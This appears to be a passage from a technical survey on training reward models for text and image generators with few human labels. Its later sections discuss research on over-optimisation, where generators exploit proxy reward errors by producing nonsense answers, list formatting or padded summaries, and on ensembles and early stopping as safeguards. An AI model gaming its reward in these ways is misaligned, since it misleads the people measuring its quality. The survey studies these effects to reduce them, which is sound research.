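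The critiques seem to matter more than the scores. A proxy that learned only from critiques recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement, the same as one that also saw the scores. A proxy trained only to predict the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even with the large batches. But the score-only proxy didn't write a critique before giving its score, which may explain part of its weakness. The experiments didn't include a proxy fitted to comparisons.

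Ye and Benton tested two rules for choosing which outputs the expert critiqued. One favoured outputs that the proxy scored inconsistently, and the other favoured those on which the proxy disagreed with the expert. Neither rule made a difference. This doesn't contradict the gains from exploration in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, because Ye and Benton tested selection only for grading prompts, which could hold just five or ten critiques.

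Writing a critique also takes a person far longer than choosing between two outputs. The 20-fold reduction on stories corresponds to about 7,500 critiques. At 15 minutes each, these would take 1,875 hours, enough for about 56,000 comparisons at two minutes each. Written feedback therefore makes most sense when experts spend most of their time reading the output, as with a long research plan, because explaining the verdict then adds relatively little time. Human critiques may also be shorter and less consistent than a language model's. Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two seeds.

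## How few judgements are enough for image generators?

People can judge pictures quickly. In one experiment, researchers labelled about 900 in 15 minutes. But the number of labels a reward model needs depends mainly on what it has to learn. A few minutes of labelling can stop a generator from producing watermarks, while reward models that predict people's general taste use hundreds of thousands or even millions of comparisons.

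### From a pretrained network to an image score

Many image reward models start from CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match pictures with their captions. One network turns the picture into a vector, and the other does the same with the prompt. The more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, the higher the score. PickScore and the first versions of the Human Preference Score (HPS) fine-tune CLIP on people's choices between images. Newer reward models, such as HPSv3, add a scoring head to a vision-language model, which processes the picture and the prompt together.

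A reward model can learn to detect a narrow fault from few labels because the pretrained network probably already has features that respond to it, and people rarely disagree about whether an image has the fault. General taste depends on composition, realism, colour and faithfulness to the prompt, and the importance of each varies with the prompt and the person, so the reward model has more weights to estimate and the labels are noisier.

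### Removing one fault from a frozen generator

*Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) works with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture appears. The researchers marked each generated picture as acceptable or not. Absolute labels like these suit rare faults better than comparisons do. If 11.4 per cent of pictures have a watermark, about 80 per cent of random pairs contain two clean pictures or two watermarked ones, and comparing the pictures in those pairs would reveal almost nothing about watermarks.

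A small reward model learned from these labels to estimate r, the probability that a picture is acceptable. The generator's own weights stayed fixed, and the reward model changed only how it drew samples. The aim was to give each picture a new probability proportional to

original probability × r.

A picture with r = 0.01 then becomes 99 times rarer relative to one with r = 0.99. To approximate this, the program calculates at each step which small change to the picture would raise log r fastest, multiplies that change by a guidance weight, and adds it to the generator's denoising step. A weight of 1 corresponds to the formula above, and a weight of 2 replaces r with r². Yoon and colleagues used a weight of 1 for handwritten digits and 4 for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator.

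A reward model trained only on finished pictures gives poor guidance on noisy ones. For simpler tasks, the team trained the reward model on noisy copies of the labelled pictures. For harder tasks, they had the diffusion model predict the finished picture at each step and used the reward model to score that prediction. This let them start from ResNet18, a small network already trained to classify photographs.

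When faults were rare, they trained an ensemble of five reward models. They trained each one on all the faulty pictures and an equal number of acceptable ones, drawn at random from a larger pool. They then multiplied the five scores, so a single low score was enough to steer the generator away from a picture. Five scores of 0.9 give 0.59, but changing one of them to 0.1 gives 0.07.

| Fault to remove | Faulty pictures used in training | Labelling time | Faulty before | Faulty after |
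|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s with a crossbar | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 30 | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish, the tench | 30 | At most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Bedrooms that look broken | 100 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| Unwanted text in pictures of people | 100 | At most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

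Yoon and colleagues say they used fewer than 100 labels in most set-ups, but the total was about 100 for the digits, 600 for the unwanted text and 900 for the bedrooms. Their figure better matches the number of pictures that each reward model trained on, which was 20 for the digits, 60 for the churches and the fish, and 200 for the unwanted text and the bedrooms. People had to look at many more pictures than that because they had to find the faulty ones first.

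The ensemble made better use of the acceptable pictures than a single reward model. On the churches, a reward model trained on 30 faulty and 30 acceptable pictures left watermarks on 3.0 per cent of outputs. Giving a single model 150 acceptable pictures raised this to 3.8 per cent, while the ensemble reduced it to 1.4 per cent. A stronger form of guidance then cut it to 0.76 per cent.

The tench task was different because most of the original pictures were faulty. The team labelled 10 faulty and 10 acceptable pictures, trained a reward model, and repeated this twice with pictures from the guided generator. After three rounds, 2.2 per cent of pictures still had faces, compared with 6.8 per cent when all 60 labelled pictures came from the original generator. This is further evidence that labels on current outputs are more useful than labels on old ones. But faulty pictures became harder to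 find. At the measured rate of 7.5 per cent, the team would have to check about 130 pictures to find ten faulty ones for the third round.

Guidance also worked better than generating pictures normally and discarding the low-scoring ones. With the reward model from the first tench round, guidance left faces in 17.8 per cent of pictures. Rejecting every picture that scored below 0.8 discarded three quarters of the output, and 29.8 per cent of the remaining pictures still had faces.

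The method can only suppress unacceptable pictures, not improve the acceptable ones. The researchers also supplied the labels themselves, using concrete criteria, so the experiments had little of the disagreement found among hired labellers. Checking the results took thousands more labels, and the researchers judged only by eye whether the remaining pictures were still varied.

### Five hundred good pictures instead of comparisons

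A developer may find it easier to collect pictures of the desired kind than to list every fault. In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used such a collection to train a reward model called GAN-RM without asking anyone to compare images. They took 500 images from JourneyDB, a collection of Midjourney pictures, and trained a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder to distinguish them from the outputs of the generator they wanted to improve. The reward is the network's confidence that a picture comes from the collection.

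In theory, this reward tells the generator to copy the collection. Let t be the probability of a picture in the collection and g its probability under the generator. The best possible classifier, trained on equal numbers of both, gives a confidence of t/(t + g), and the logarithm of its odds is log(t/g). If that logarithm serves as the reward with a KL penalty of strength 1, the ideal generator has probabilities proportional to

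g × e^(log(t/g)) = t.

The method therefore learns people's preferences only as far as the collection reflects them. GAN-RM also scores the picture without using the prompt, so it can't penalise an attractive picture that doesn't match it.

The generator made ten pictures for each prompt, and GAN-RM picked the best and worst to form a pair for DPO. After each of three rounds of training, the team retrained GAN-RM on the generator's new outputs. They compared the results with those of Diffusion-DPO, which tuned the same generators on about 1 million human comparisons from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. In the table, FID measures the distance from JourneyDB's images, so lower is better, while higher is better for the other scores. SD 1.5 is an early version of Stable Diffusion, and SDXL is its larger successor.

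| Generator | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, original | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.460 | 0.277 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.869 | 0.281 |
| SD 1.5, GAN-RM | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 | 0.281 |
| SDXL, original | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.235 | 0.293 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.628 | 0.301 |
| SDXL, GAN-RM | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.305 | 0.296 |

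On SD 1.5, training on 500 pictures matched or beat training on a million comparisons. On SDXL, GAN-RM won only on FID, which favours it because its target pictures came from the same collection as FID's reference pictures. On the three scores that predict human preference, it achieved between 18 and 42 per cent of Diffusion-DPO's improvement. GAN-RM probably did worse on SDXL because SDXL's pictures were already closer to the collection, which left less to gain by imitating it.

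The only direct human test compared SD 1.5 tuned with GAN-RM to the original model. Fourteen volunteers judged pictures for 50 prompts and preferred the tuned model's pictures 74.4 per cent of the time. They didn't see Diffusion-DPO's pictures, so the claim that GAN-RM matches Diffusion-DPO depends on automatic scores from reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices.

Safety needed a much larger collection than image quality. Liu and colleagues used 15,690 safe images, and a measure of inappropriate content fell from 42 to 18 for SD 1.5. But CLIP's measure of how well images match their prompts also fell, from 0.698 to 0.591. "Safe" covers far more kinds of image than "has no watermark", which may be why the narrow faults took far fewer labels.

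### Learning one user's taste from a few choices

Two users can want different pictures for the same prompt, but a collection of good pictures represents only one standard. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) presents PIGReward, a system that adapts to a user without further training. A vision-language model writes an explanation of each of the user's earlier choices. A second model uses these explanations to list the qualities the user seems to care about, then scores two new pictures on each quality and picks the one with the higher total.

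The researchers tested it on three existing datasets and on PIGBench, a new one for which 75 people ranked sets of four images. The table shows how often each system picked the image the user preferred.

| Dataset | Earlier choices per user | Best general reward model | GPT-4o with the user's choices | PIGReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 8 | 59.9% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| PIP | 5 | 51.7% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
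| PASTA | 4 | 69.9% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| PIGBench | 5 to 15 | 67.9% | 64.2% | 84.9% |

The largest gain came on PIGBench, which favoured personalisation. Its prompts were short and open to interpretation, and the researchers removed sets of pictures on which users were unlikely to disagree. Judging from the percentages, the test also probably had only about a hundred pairs, so the 95 per cent interval for PIGReward's score would be about 77 to 91 per cent. On Pick-a-Pic, whose prompts came from ordinary use, the gain over the best general reward model was about four points.

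As with PReF on text, a user's few choices are only part of the data. Lee and colleagues had trained both models on other people's choices from Pick-a-Pic, using about 4,000 examples of reasoning written by GPT-4o. Without this training, the same procedure was right 48.9 per cent of the time on Pick-a-Pic and 56.9 per cent on PIGBench. The user's own choices also matter, since accuracy rose steadily as their number grew from one to eight.

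### Written criteria from a hundred pairs

Auto-Rubric turns comparisons of text into written criteria, and the same approach works for images. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a vision-language model writes five candidate sets of criteria for each pair, and a separate call checks whether each set leads to the recorded choice. The model then merges the sets that pass into a single list. The method needed as few as 100 pairs. One list has ten themes, including lighting, anatomy and legible text.

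The table shows agreement with human choices on two tests. HPDv3 is the dataset behind HPSv3, and Multimodal RewardBench 2 is a newer collection with expert labels.

| Judge | HPDv3 | HPDv3, with criteria | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Multimodal RewardBench 2, with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2% | 70.2% | 57.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 76.1% | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 78.3% | 75.1% | 78.9% |

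The choice of judge mattered more than the criteria. Gemini without the criteria beat Qwen with them by 6 points on the first test and 12 on the second. Writing 20 candidate sets of criteria per pair instead of five, from the same labels, raised Qwen's accuracy on HPDv3 from 70.2 to 74.4 per cent.

Much of the judges' error comes from the order in which they see the two pictures. Qwen judged 84.5 per cent of HPDv3 pairs correctly in the original order but 49.9 per cent with the pictures swapped. The criteria reduced this gap by only 3 points. Adding human examples with explanations, taken from the benchmark's own training data, narrowed the gap to about 10 points and raised average accuracy to 85.0 per cent. Examples of how to apply a standard may therefore help more than a list of standards alone.

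The criteria also helped slightly when the judge's choices were the reward for training a generator. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 on GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. Training with Gemini as an ordinary judge raised this to 0.77, and adding the criteria raised it to 0.80. Most of the improvement therefore required no new preference labels, but it required a call to a large commercial model for every pair of pictures.

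### What a million comparisons add

General reward models have to work for any user and any prompt, and their datasets have grown accordingly. ImageReward learned from 137,000 expert comparisons in 2023, and HPSv3 learned from about 1.2 million in 2025. *HPSv3++* (2026) adds 212,000 new comparisons to HPSv3's training. The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out human choices from ImageReward's dataset and on the two tests above.

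| Reward model | Human comparisons | ImageReward's test | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 | 65.1% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | 65.7% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| PickScore | About 1 million | 61.6% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | About 1.2 million | 66.8% | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| HPSv3++ | About 1.2 million and 212,000 | 66.0% | 86.7% | Not tested |

Accuracy on ImageReward's test rose by less than 2 points with nearly nine times as many training comparisons. Disagreement between labellers probably limits further gains. HPSv3 has a much larger lead on HPDv3, but those pairs come from its own dataset. The models also use different networks, so the table can't isolate the effect of more labels.

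Ban and colleagues tested this more directly. They took versions of their Arena reward model from four points in a single pass through its data and used each to train the generator FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged the resulting generators against the original on 1,000 prompts.

| Comparisons seen by the reward model | Win rate over the original generator |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
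| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons added 7 points, and the next 5.5 million added 3.5. Sampling error is about 3 points either way, and each figure comes from one training run. The versions with fewer comparisons were also unfinished models, not models fully trained on less data, which may make small datasets look worse than they are.

The measured benefit also depends on which model judges the images. With Gemini as the judge, the generator trained with the full Arena model had a win rate of 64.2 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for the one trained with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the order reversed, with 56.1 per cent for Arena and 61.1 per cent for PickScore.

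Ban and colleagues achieved all of these gains by combining the Arena model with checklists that test whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for and, where the prompt is strict, nothing else. The win rate was only 50.7 per cent when the Arena model was the sole reward, partly because of over-optimisation, and 36.6 per cent when the checklist for requested content was used alone. The finished system, which also has detectors for known faults, gained 69 points on Arena's public leaderboard. On the standard Elo scale, that means people would choose its pictures over the original generator's about 60 per cent of the time.

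More comparisons can even reduce a network's ability to understand a picture. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* compared HPSv3 with the vision-language model it started from by asking which of two captions fitted a picture. On average, accuracy fell from 89.4 to 76.5 per cent after training on human choices. A reward r(picture, prompt) can be split into two parts,

r = quality of the picture + match between picture and prompt.

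When two pictures share a prompt, the preferred one often both looks better and matches the prompt better, so the network can predict the choice from looks alone. When one picture has two captions, the quality term is the same for both and cancels out, so the difference in reward depends only on how well each caption matches the picture. For example, a picture of a black mug with red liquid can be paired with a correct caption and one that swaps the colours.

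The researchers made 37,444 such pairs from existing datasets on counting, colours and positions, without asking anyone for new labels. They trained a 2-billion-parameter network on these and 119,765 ordinary comparisons from ImageReward's dataset. The network was 66.3 per cent accurate on ImageReward's test, close to the 66.8 per cent of HPSv3, which was trained on far more comparisons. When it chose the best of 50 pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, a fast generator, 78.1 per cent of its choices passed GenEval, against 75.7 per cent for the next-best reward model. GenEval tests the same skills that the extra pairs cover, so this advantage may not extend to general taste.

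### Old reward models and new generators

HPSv3's accuracy falls from 76.9 per cent on HPDv3 to 60.2 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench 2. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lose less than 2 points between the same tests, so greater difficulty alone doesn't explain HPSv3's drop. HPSv3 has probably learned patterns specific to its own dataset, though the two tests differ in their labellers as well as their pictures.

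*HPSv3++* gives a more direct test on newer pictures. It used Qwen-Image, a strong generator absent from HPSv3's training data, to make six pictures for each prompt. People compared pairs of these, once for faithfulness to the prompt and once for appearance. HPSv3 picked the preferred picture in 73.3 per cent of the test pairs for faithfulness and 74.5 per cent for appearance.

Those figures are too generous, because before making the test set the researchers discarded every human label that both HPSv3 and another automatic judge contradicted. This cut the faithfulness labels from 145,000 to 95,000 and the appearance labels from 164,000 to 117,000. If the test pairs are typical, HPSv3 agreed with only about 48 per cent of the original faithfulness labels and 53 per cent of the original appearance labels, no better than guessing. Noise in the labels may be part of the reason, since six pictures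 from one strong generator can be very similar.

The new labels helped more with faithfulness than with appearance. After the researchers rebuilt HPSv3 on a newer network, training it on the new labels raised its accuracy from 67.4 to 79.8 per cent on faithfulness and from 67.2 to 74.7 per cent on appearance. Its accuracy on HPDv3 fell from 77.6 to 76.5 per cent. A second stage of training then raised accuracy to 88.1 per cent on faithfulness, 79.1 on appearance and 86.7 on HPDv3. This stage needed no more human judgements, because it reused the appearance labels and added unlabelled pictures from weak and strong generators. It also taught the network to estimate how capable a picture's generator was. That estimate could be a shortcut to the right answer on HPDv3, which covers old and new generators, because people usually prefer the stronger generator's pictures. It can't explain the gain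 in faithfulness, because every picture in that comparison came from Qwen-Image.

A test with human judges avoids the problem of the filtered labels. The researchers trained Qwen-Image with each reward model and showed 12 people the results for 100 prompts. They preferred the version trained with HPSv3++ 77.5 per cent of the time. The new labels also came from Qwen-Image's pictures, so the test doesn't show how well HPSv3++ would judge later generators.

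## What happens when a generator is optimised against a reward model fitted to little data?

Every reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimising a generator for high scores favours both kinds of output. A reward model fitted to fewer labels usually makes larger errors, so less of the generator's apparent improvement is real.

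### Selecting for quality and for error

In the simplest case, the proxy score is the true reward plus noise that is unrelated to the output's quality. If both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, outputs with proxy score s have an average true reward of

s × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the noise in the reward model's scores has the same variance as the true reward, half of the apparent gain is real. If the noise has a quarter of that variance, 80 per cent is real. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the generator draws 100 outputs. A perfect reward model would pick an output with an average true reward of 2.5. With equal variances, the chosen output has an average proxy score of 3.5 but an average true reward of 1.8. With the smaller noise, the average proxy score is 2.8 and the average true reward is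 2.2.

This kind of noise can't make the true reward fall. The same fraction of the gain is real at every proxy score, so a higher score always means a higher true reward on average. Gao and colleagues, who proved the formula, concluded that any fall must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or errors that appear when outputs no longer resemble the training data.

A single rare fault can make the true reward fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Suppose one output in 1,000 repeats a phrase endlessly, and the proxy gives it a score of 5 although its true reward is −3. The other outputs follow the example with the smaller noise. The output with the highest proxy score then has an average true reward of 1.3 in a sample of 10 and 1.7 in a sample of 100. In a sample of 1,000, the average falls to −0.8, because a sample that large has a 63 per cent chance of containing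 a faulty output.

A small dataset may not reveal the fault. Five hundred comparisons contain 1,000 outputs, and 37 per cent of such datasets would include no faulty output. Held-out accuracy would hardly change either, because the fault is just as rare in held-out pairs.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall systematically, in 2022, using proxies trained on a gold model's labels. One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The table shows the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy chose as n increased.

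| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 100 answers to choose from, the proxy replaced the correct answer with nonsense that it scored almost four times as high. The gold model also wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge.

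Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score over the original generator. The fitted formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Roughly, α measures the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the losses build up. For best-of-n, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and takes about 150 samples. At a KL divergence of 16, the gain is gone. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and halving β doubles the peak's height.

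Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it using results for n up to 1,000 and it then predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning reached its peak at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) later calculated the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence. In their tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to that limit, while three common training algorithms fell well short.

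### The threshold at 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. More data generally raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although α and β changed less regularly with dataset size than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing.

A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on unseen pairs only to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. For a well-calibrated model that is equally confident about every pair, these losses correspond to accuracies of about 56, 57 and 64 per cent. The model was therefore limited by the number of different comparisons, not the number of training steps.

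Larger proxy reward models improved faster above the threshold but needed about as many comparisons to reach it. This is surprising, since they should have had better features to start from. Gao and colleagues noted that some of their other internal findings contradicted this result and that it might be peculiar to their set-up.

Tests with fewer labels often use only mild optimisation. Zhao and Jun, for example, had their reward models choose the best of eight answers, which gives a KL divergence of at most 1.2. Such a test can show that a small dataset is useful, but not whether the reward model would remain reliable under stronger selection.

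Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested small datasets with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxy reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a smooth curve explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores, with the gain growing as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Given this close fit, a sudden change near 2,000 comparisons is unlikely. When the gold model's choices were sampled at random under the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6 per cent of the labels changed, and the curve explained 95 per cent of the variation.

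Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons for each prompt and 600 for each training step, so the proxy with the smallest dataset, 600 comparisons, was trained on only two prompts for one step. The largest dataset covered 1,000 prompts and took 500 steps. More comparisons therefore also meant more varied prompts and more training, and 600 comparisons spread over 600 prompts might work much better. Reaching the reported peaks also requires knowing the best n for each proxy, which Aouad and colleagues found with the gold model.

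### Combining several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests a safeguard that needs no extra labels. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows an invented example in which one proxy badly overrates output A.

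| Output | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.8 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

The mean still puts A first, while the two cautious rules put B first. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula,

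combined reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. With β = 1, A gets 1.25 and B gets 1.30. The formula is a form of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues recommended, and it calls for more caution when the KL penalty is weaker.

The main experiments used 46,000 comparisons and proxies with 44 million parameters. With noiseless labels, ensembles improved the result of best-of-12,500 sampling by up to about 30 per cent over the average single proxy. With 25 per cent of the labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75 per cent. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation with the noisy labels, but the cautious rules for combining them did not.

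Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, which didn't notably reduce performance. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the gold score considerably. Generators trained with the variance rule on noisy labels beat those trained with single proxies in 63 per cent of comparisons, as scored by the gold model.

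Ensembles also helped when the researchers varied the amount of training data, and four or five members worked better than three. But the random label flips may have made the problem easier than it would be with human labellers. Ensemble members can respond differently to scattered mistakes, but a consistent bias in the labels affects them all in the same way.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

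In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which produced 25 reward models. These had nearly the same accuracy on unseen comparisons, but two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

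This disagreement made the ensembles with different pretraining more useful. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with a single reward model beat the original generator 85.3 per cent of the time. Five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3 per cent, and five with different pretraining to 90 per cent. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored the results, so it may have missed errors that it shared with the others.

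The noise formula shows why shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose the true reward and each proxy's error both have a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging five proxies cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the share of the gain that is real from 50 to 83 per cent. If half of the error variance is common to all five, averaging cuts it only to 0.6, and the real share rises to 62.5 per cent. With that much shared error, even an unlimited number of proxies would raise the real share only to 67 per cent.

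Reinforcement learning exposed several faults shared by the reward models in the ensemble. In the data on helpful answers, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the labels did not favour lists. After training with the ensemble, about half of the generator's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, although the human labels only slightly favoured length and copying. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

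Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close decisions near the training data. Far from that data, they may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is poor evidence that a score is right. A small dataset makes this worse because every model learns from the same few labels and has the same gaps.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that training on an ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but not if the members share a bias. The harm from a shared bias depends heavily on the KL penalty. With a penalty of strength 0.1, overrating an output by 0.3 makes it 20 times as likely as it should be relative to a correctly scored one, while overrating it by 0.6 makes it 400 times as likely.

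A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which uses the errors on labelled examples to set the width of an error range, and gives uncertain rewards less weight in training. The paper reports less over-optimisation on three preference datasets than with ordinary training. When labels are few, however, setting some aside to measure the errors noticeably shrinks the training set.

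### Stopping in time

Stopping training before the true reward starts to fall avoids the worst results. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than this. It made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. The penalty worked well alongside ensembles in the later study, so it may be more useful when the reward is also more reliable.

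Without a gold model, reliably finding the point where output quality starts to decline takes new human judgements. If people make 400 comparisons between outputs from two stages of training, the resulting win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That is enough to detect a clear decline, but a large expense for a team that could afford only 1,000 training labels.

One check that needs no new labels is to divide the existing ones in half and fit a reward model to each half. One reward model is used to train the generator and the other to monitor it. Bai and colleagues did this and found that the two scores diverged as the generator moved further from its starting point. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models had the same pretraining, so the gap probably understates the problem. The method also leaves only half of the labels for fitting the reward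 model that trains the generator.

Cautious ensembles make it less important to stop training at exactly the right point. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they kept the gold score close to its best value for 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 3,000 in the main experiments. The longer test used 25 per cent label noise and a small KL penalty.

Another option is to collect new labels and fit the reward model again. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the rounds' distances add up to d. Going from one round to three would add 1.1βd, but going from three to five would add only 0.5βd. Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds and that gains levelled off after three.

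### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Performance on held-out data doesn't reliably show which reward model will work best in training. Of the five proxy reward models in the ensemble study, the one with the highest loss on unseen comparisons didn't lead to over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did. Raychev and colleagues found that their less accurate judge trained the better generator, and they cite three earlier evaluations in which higher accuracy also didn't necessarily lead to a better generator.

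Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified one reason. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a generator produces answers A and B equally often. In a simple generator with one adjustable number for each answer, the push towards A is

0.5 × 0.5 × (reward of A − reward of B).

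If one reward model scores answer A 1 point above answer B, the push toward A is 0.25. If another scores A only 0.01 above B, the push is 0.0025, although both models rank the answers correctly. Multiplying all of the second model's scores by 100 would solve this problem. Rescaling would not solve it for a reward model that separates rare answers widely but gives nearly equal scores to the answers the generator usually produces, because the gaps between the rare answers would grow by the same factor.

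Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random answers to the same prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. They also proved that, for generators with a separate adjustable number for each answer, optimisation can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. It is fast if the inaccurate model scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

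An experiment tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model as the true reward. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the generator's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward kept the true ranking of answers but shrank the gaps between their scores. All the rewards were put on a common scale before the variance was measured.

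| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% from the generator | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% from the generator | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% from the generator | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, none from the generator | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
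| True ranking with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A reward that ranked outputs in the same order as the true reward, but with small gaps between their scores, improved the generator much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

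After one pass, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. A measure combining accuracy and variance correlated at 0.94 with the rise in true reward, but all these figures come from only a handful of rewards.

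In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every generator tested, and its own score rose the most, but its poor accuracy kept this from producing a larger rise in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between generators, so a public benchmark ranking isn't enough to choose one.

For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters. A team that plans to use reinforcement learning can measure reward variance without any new labels by scoring several of the generator's answers to each prompt. Measuring accuracy on those answers requires new comparisons, which are worth collecting. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that did well on UltraFeedback's answers but poorly on the generator's own trained the generator poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

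## Do results from small datasets hold at larger scale?

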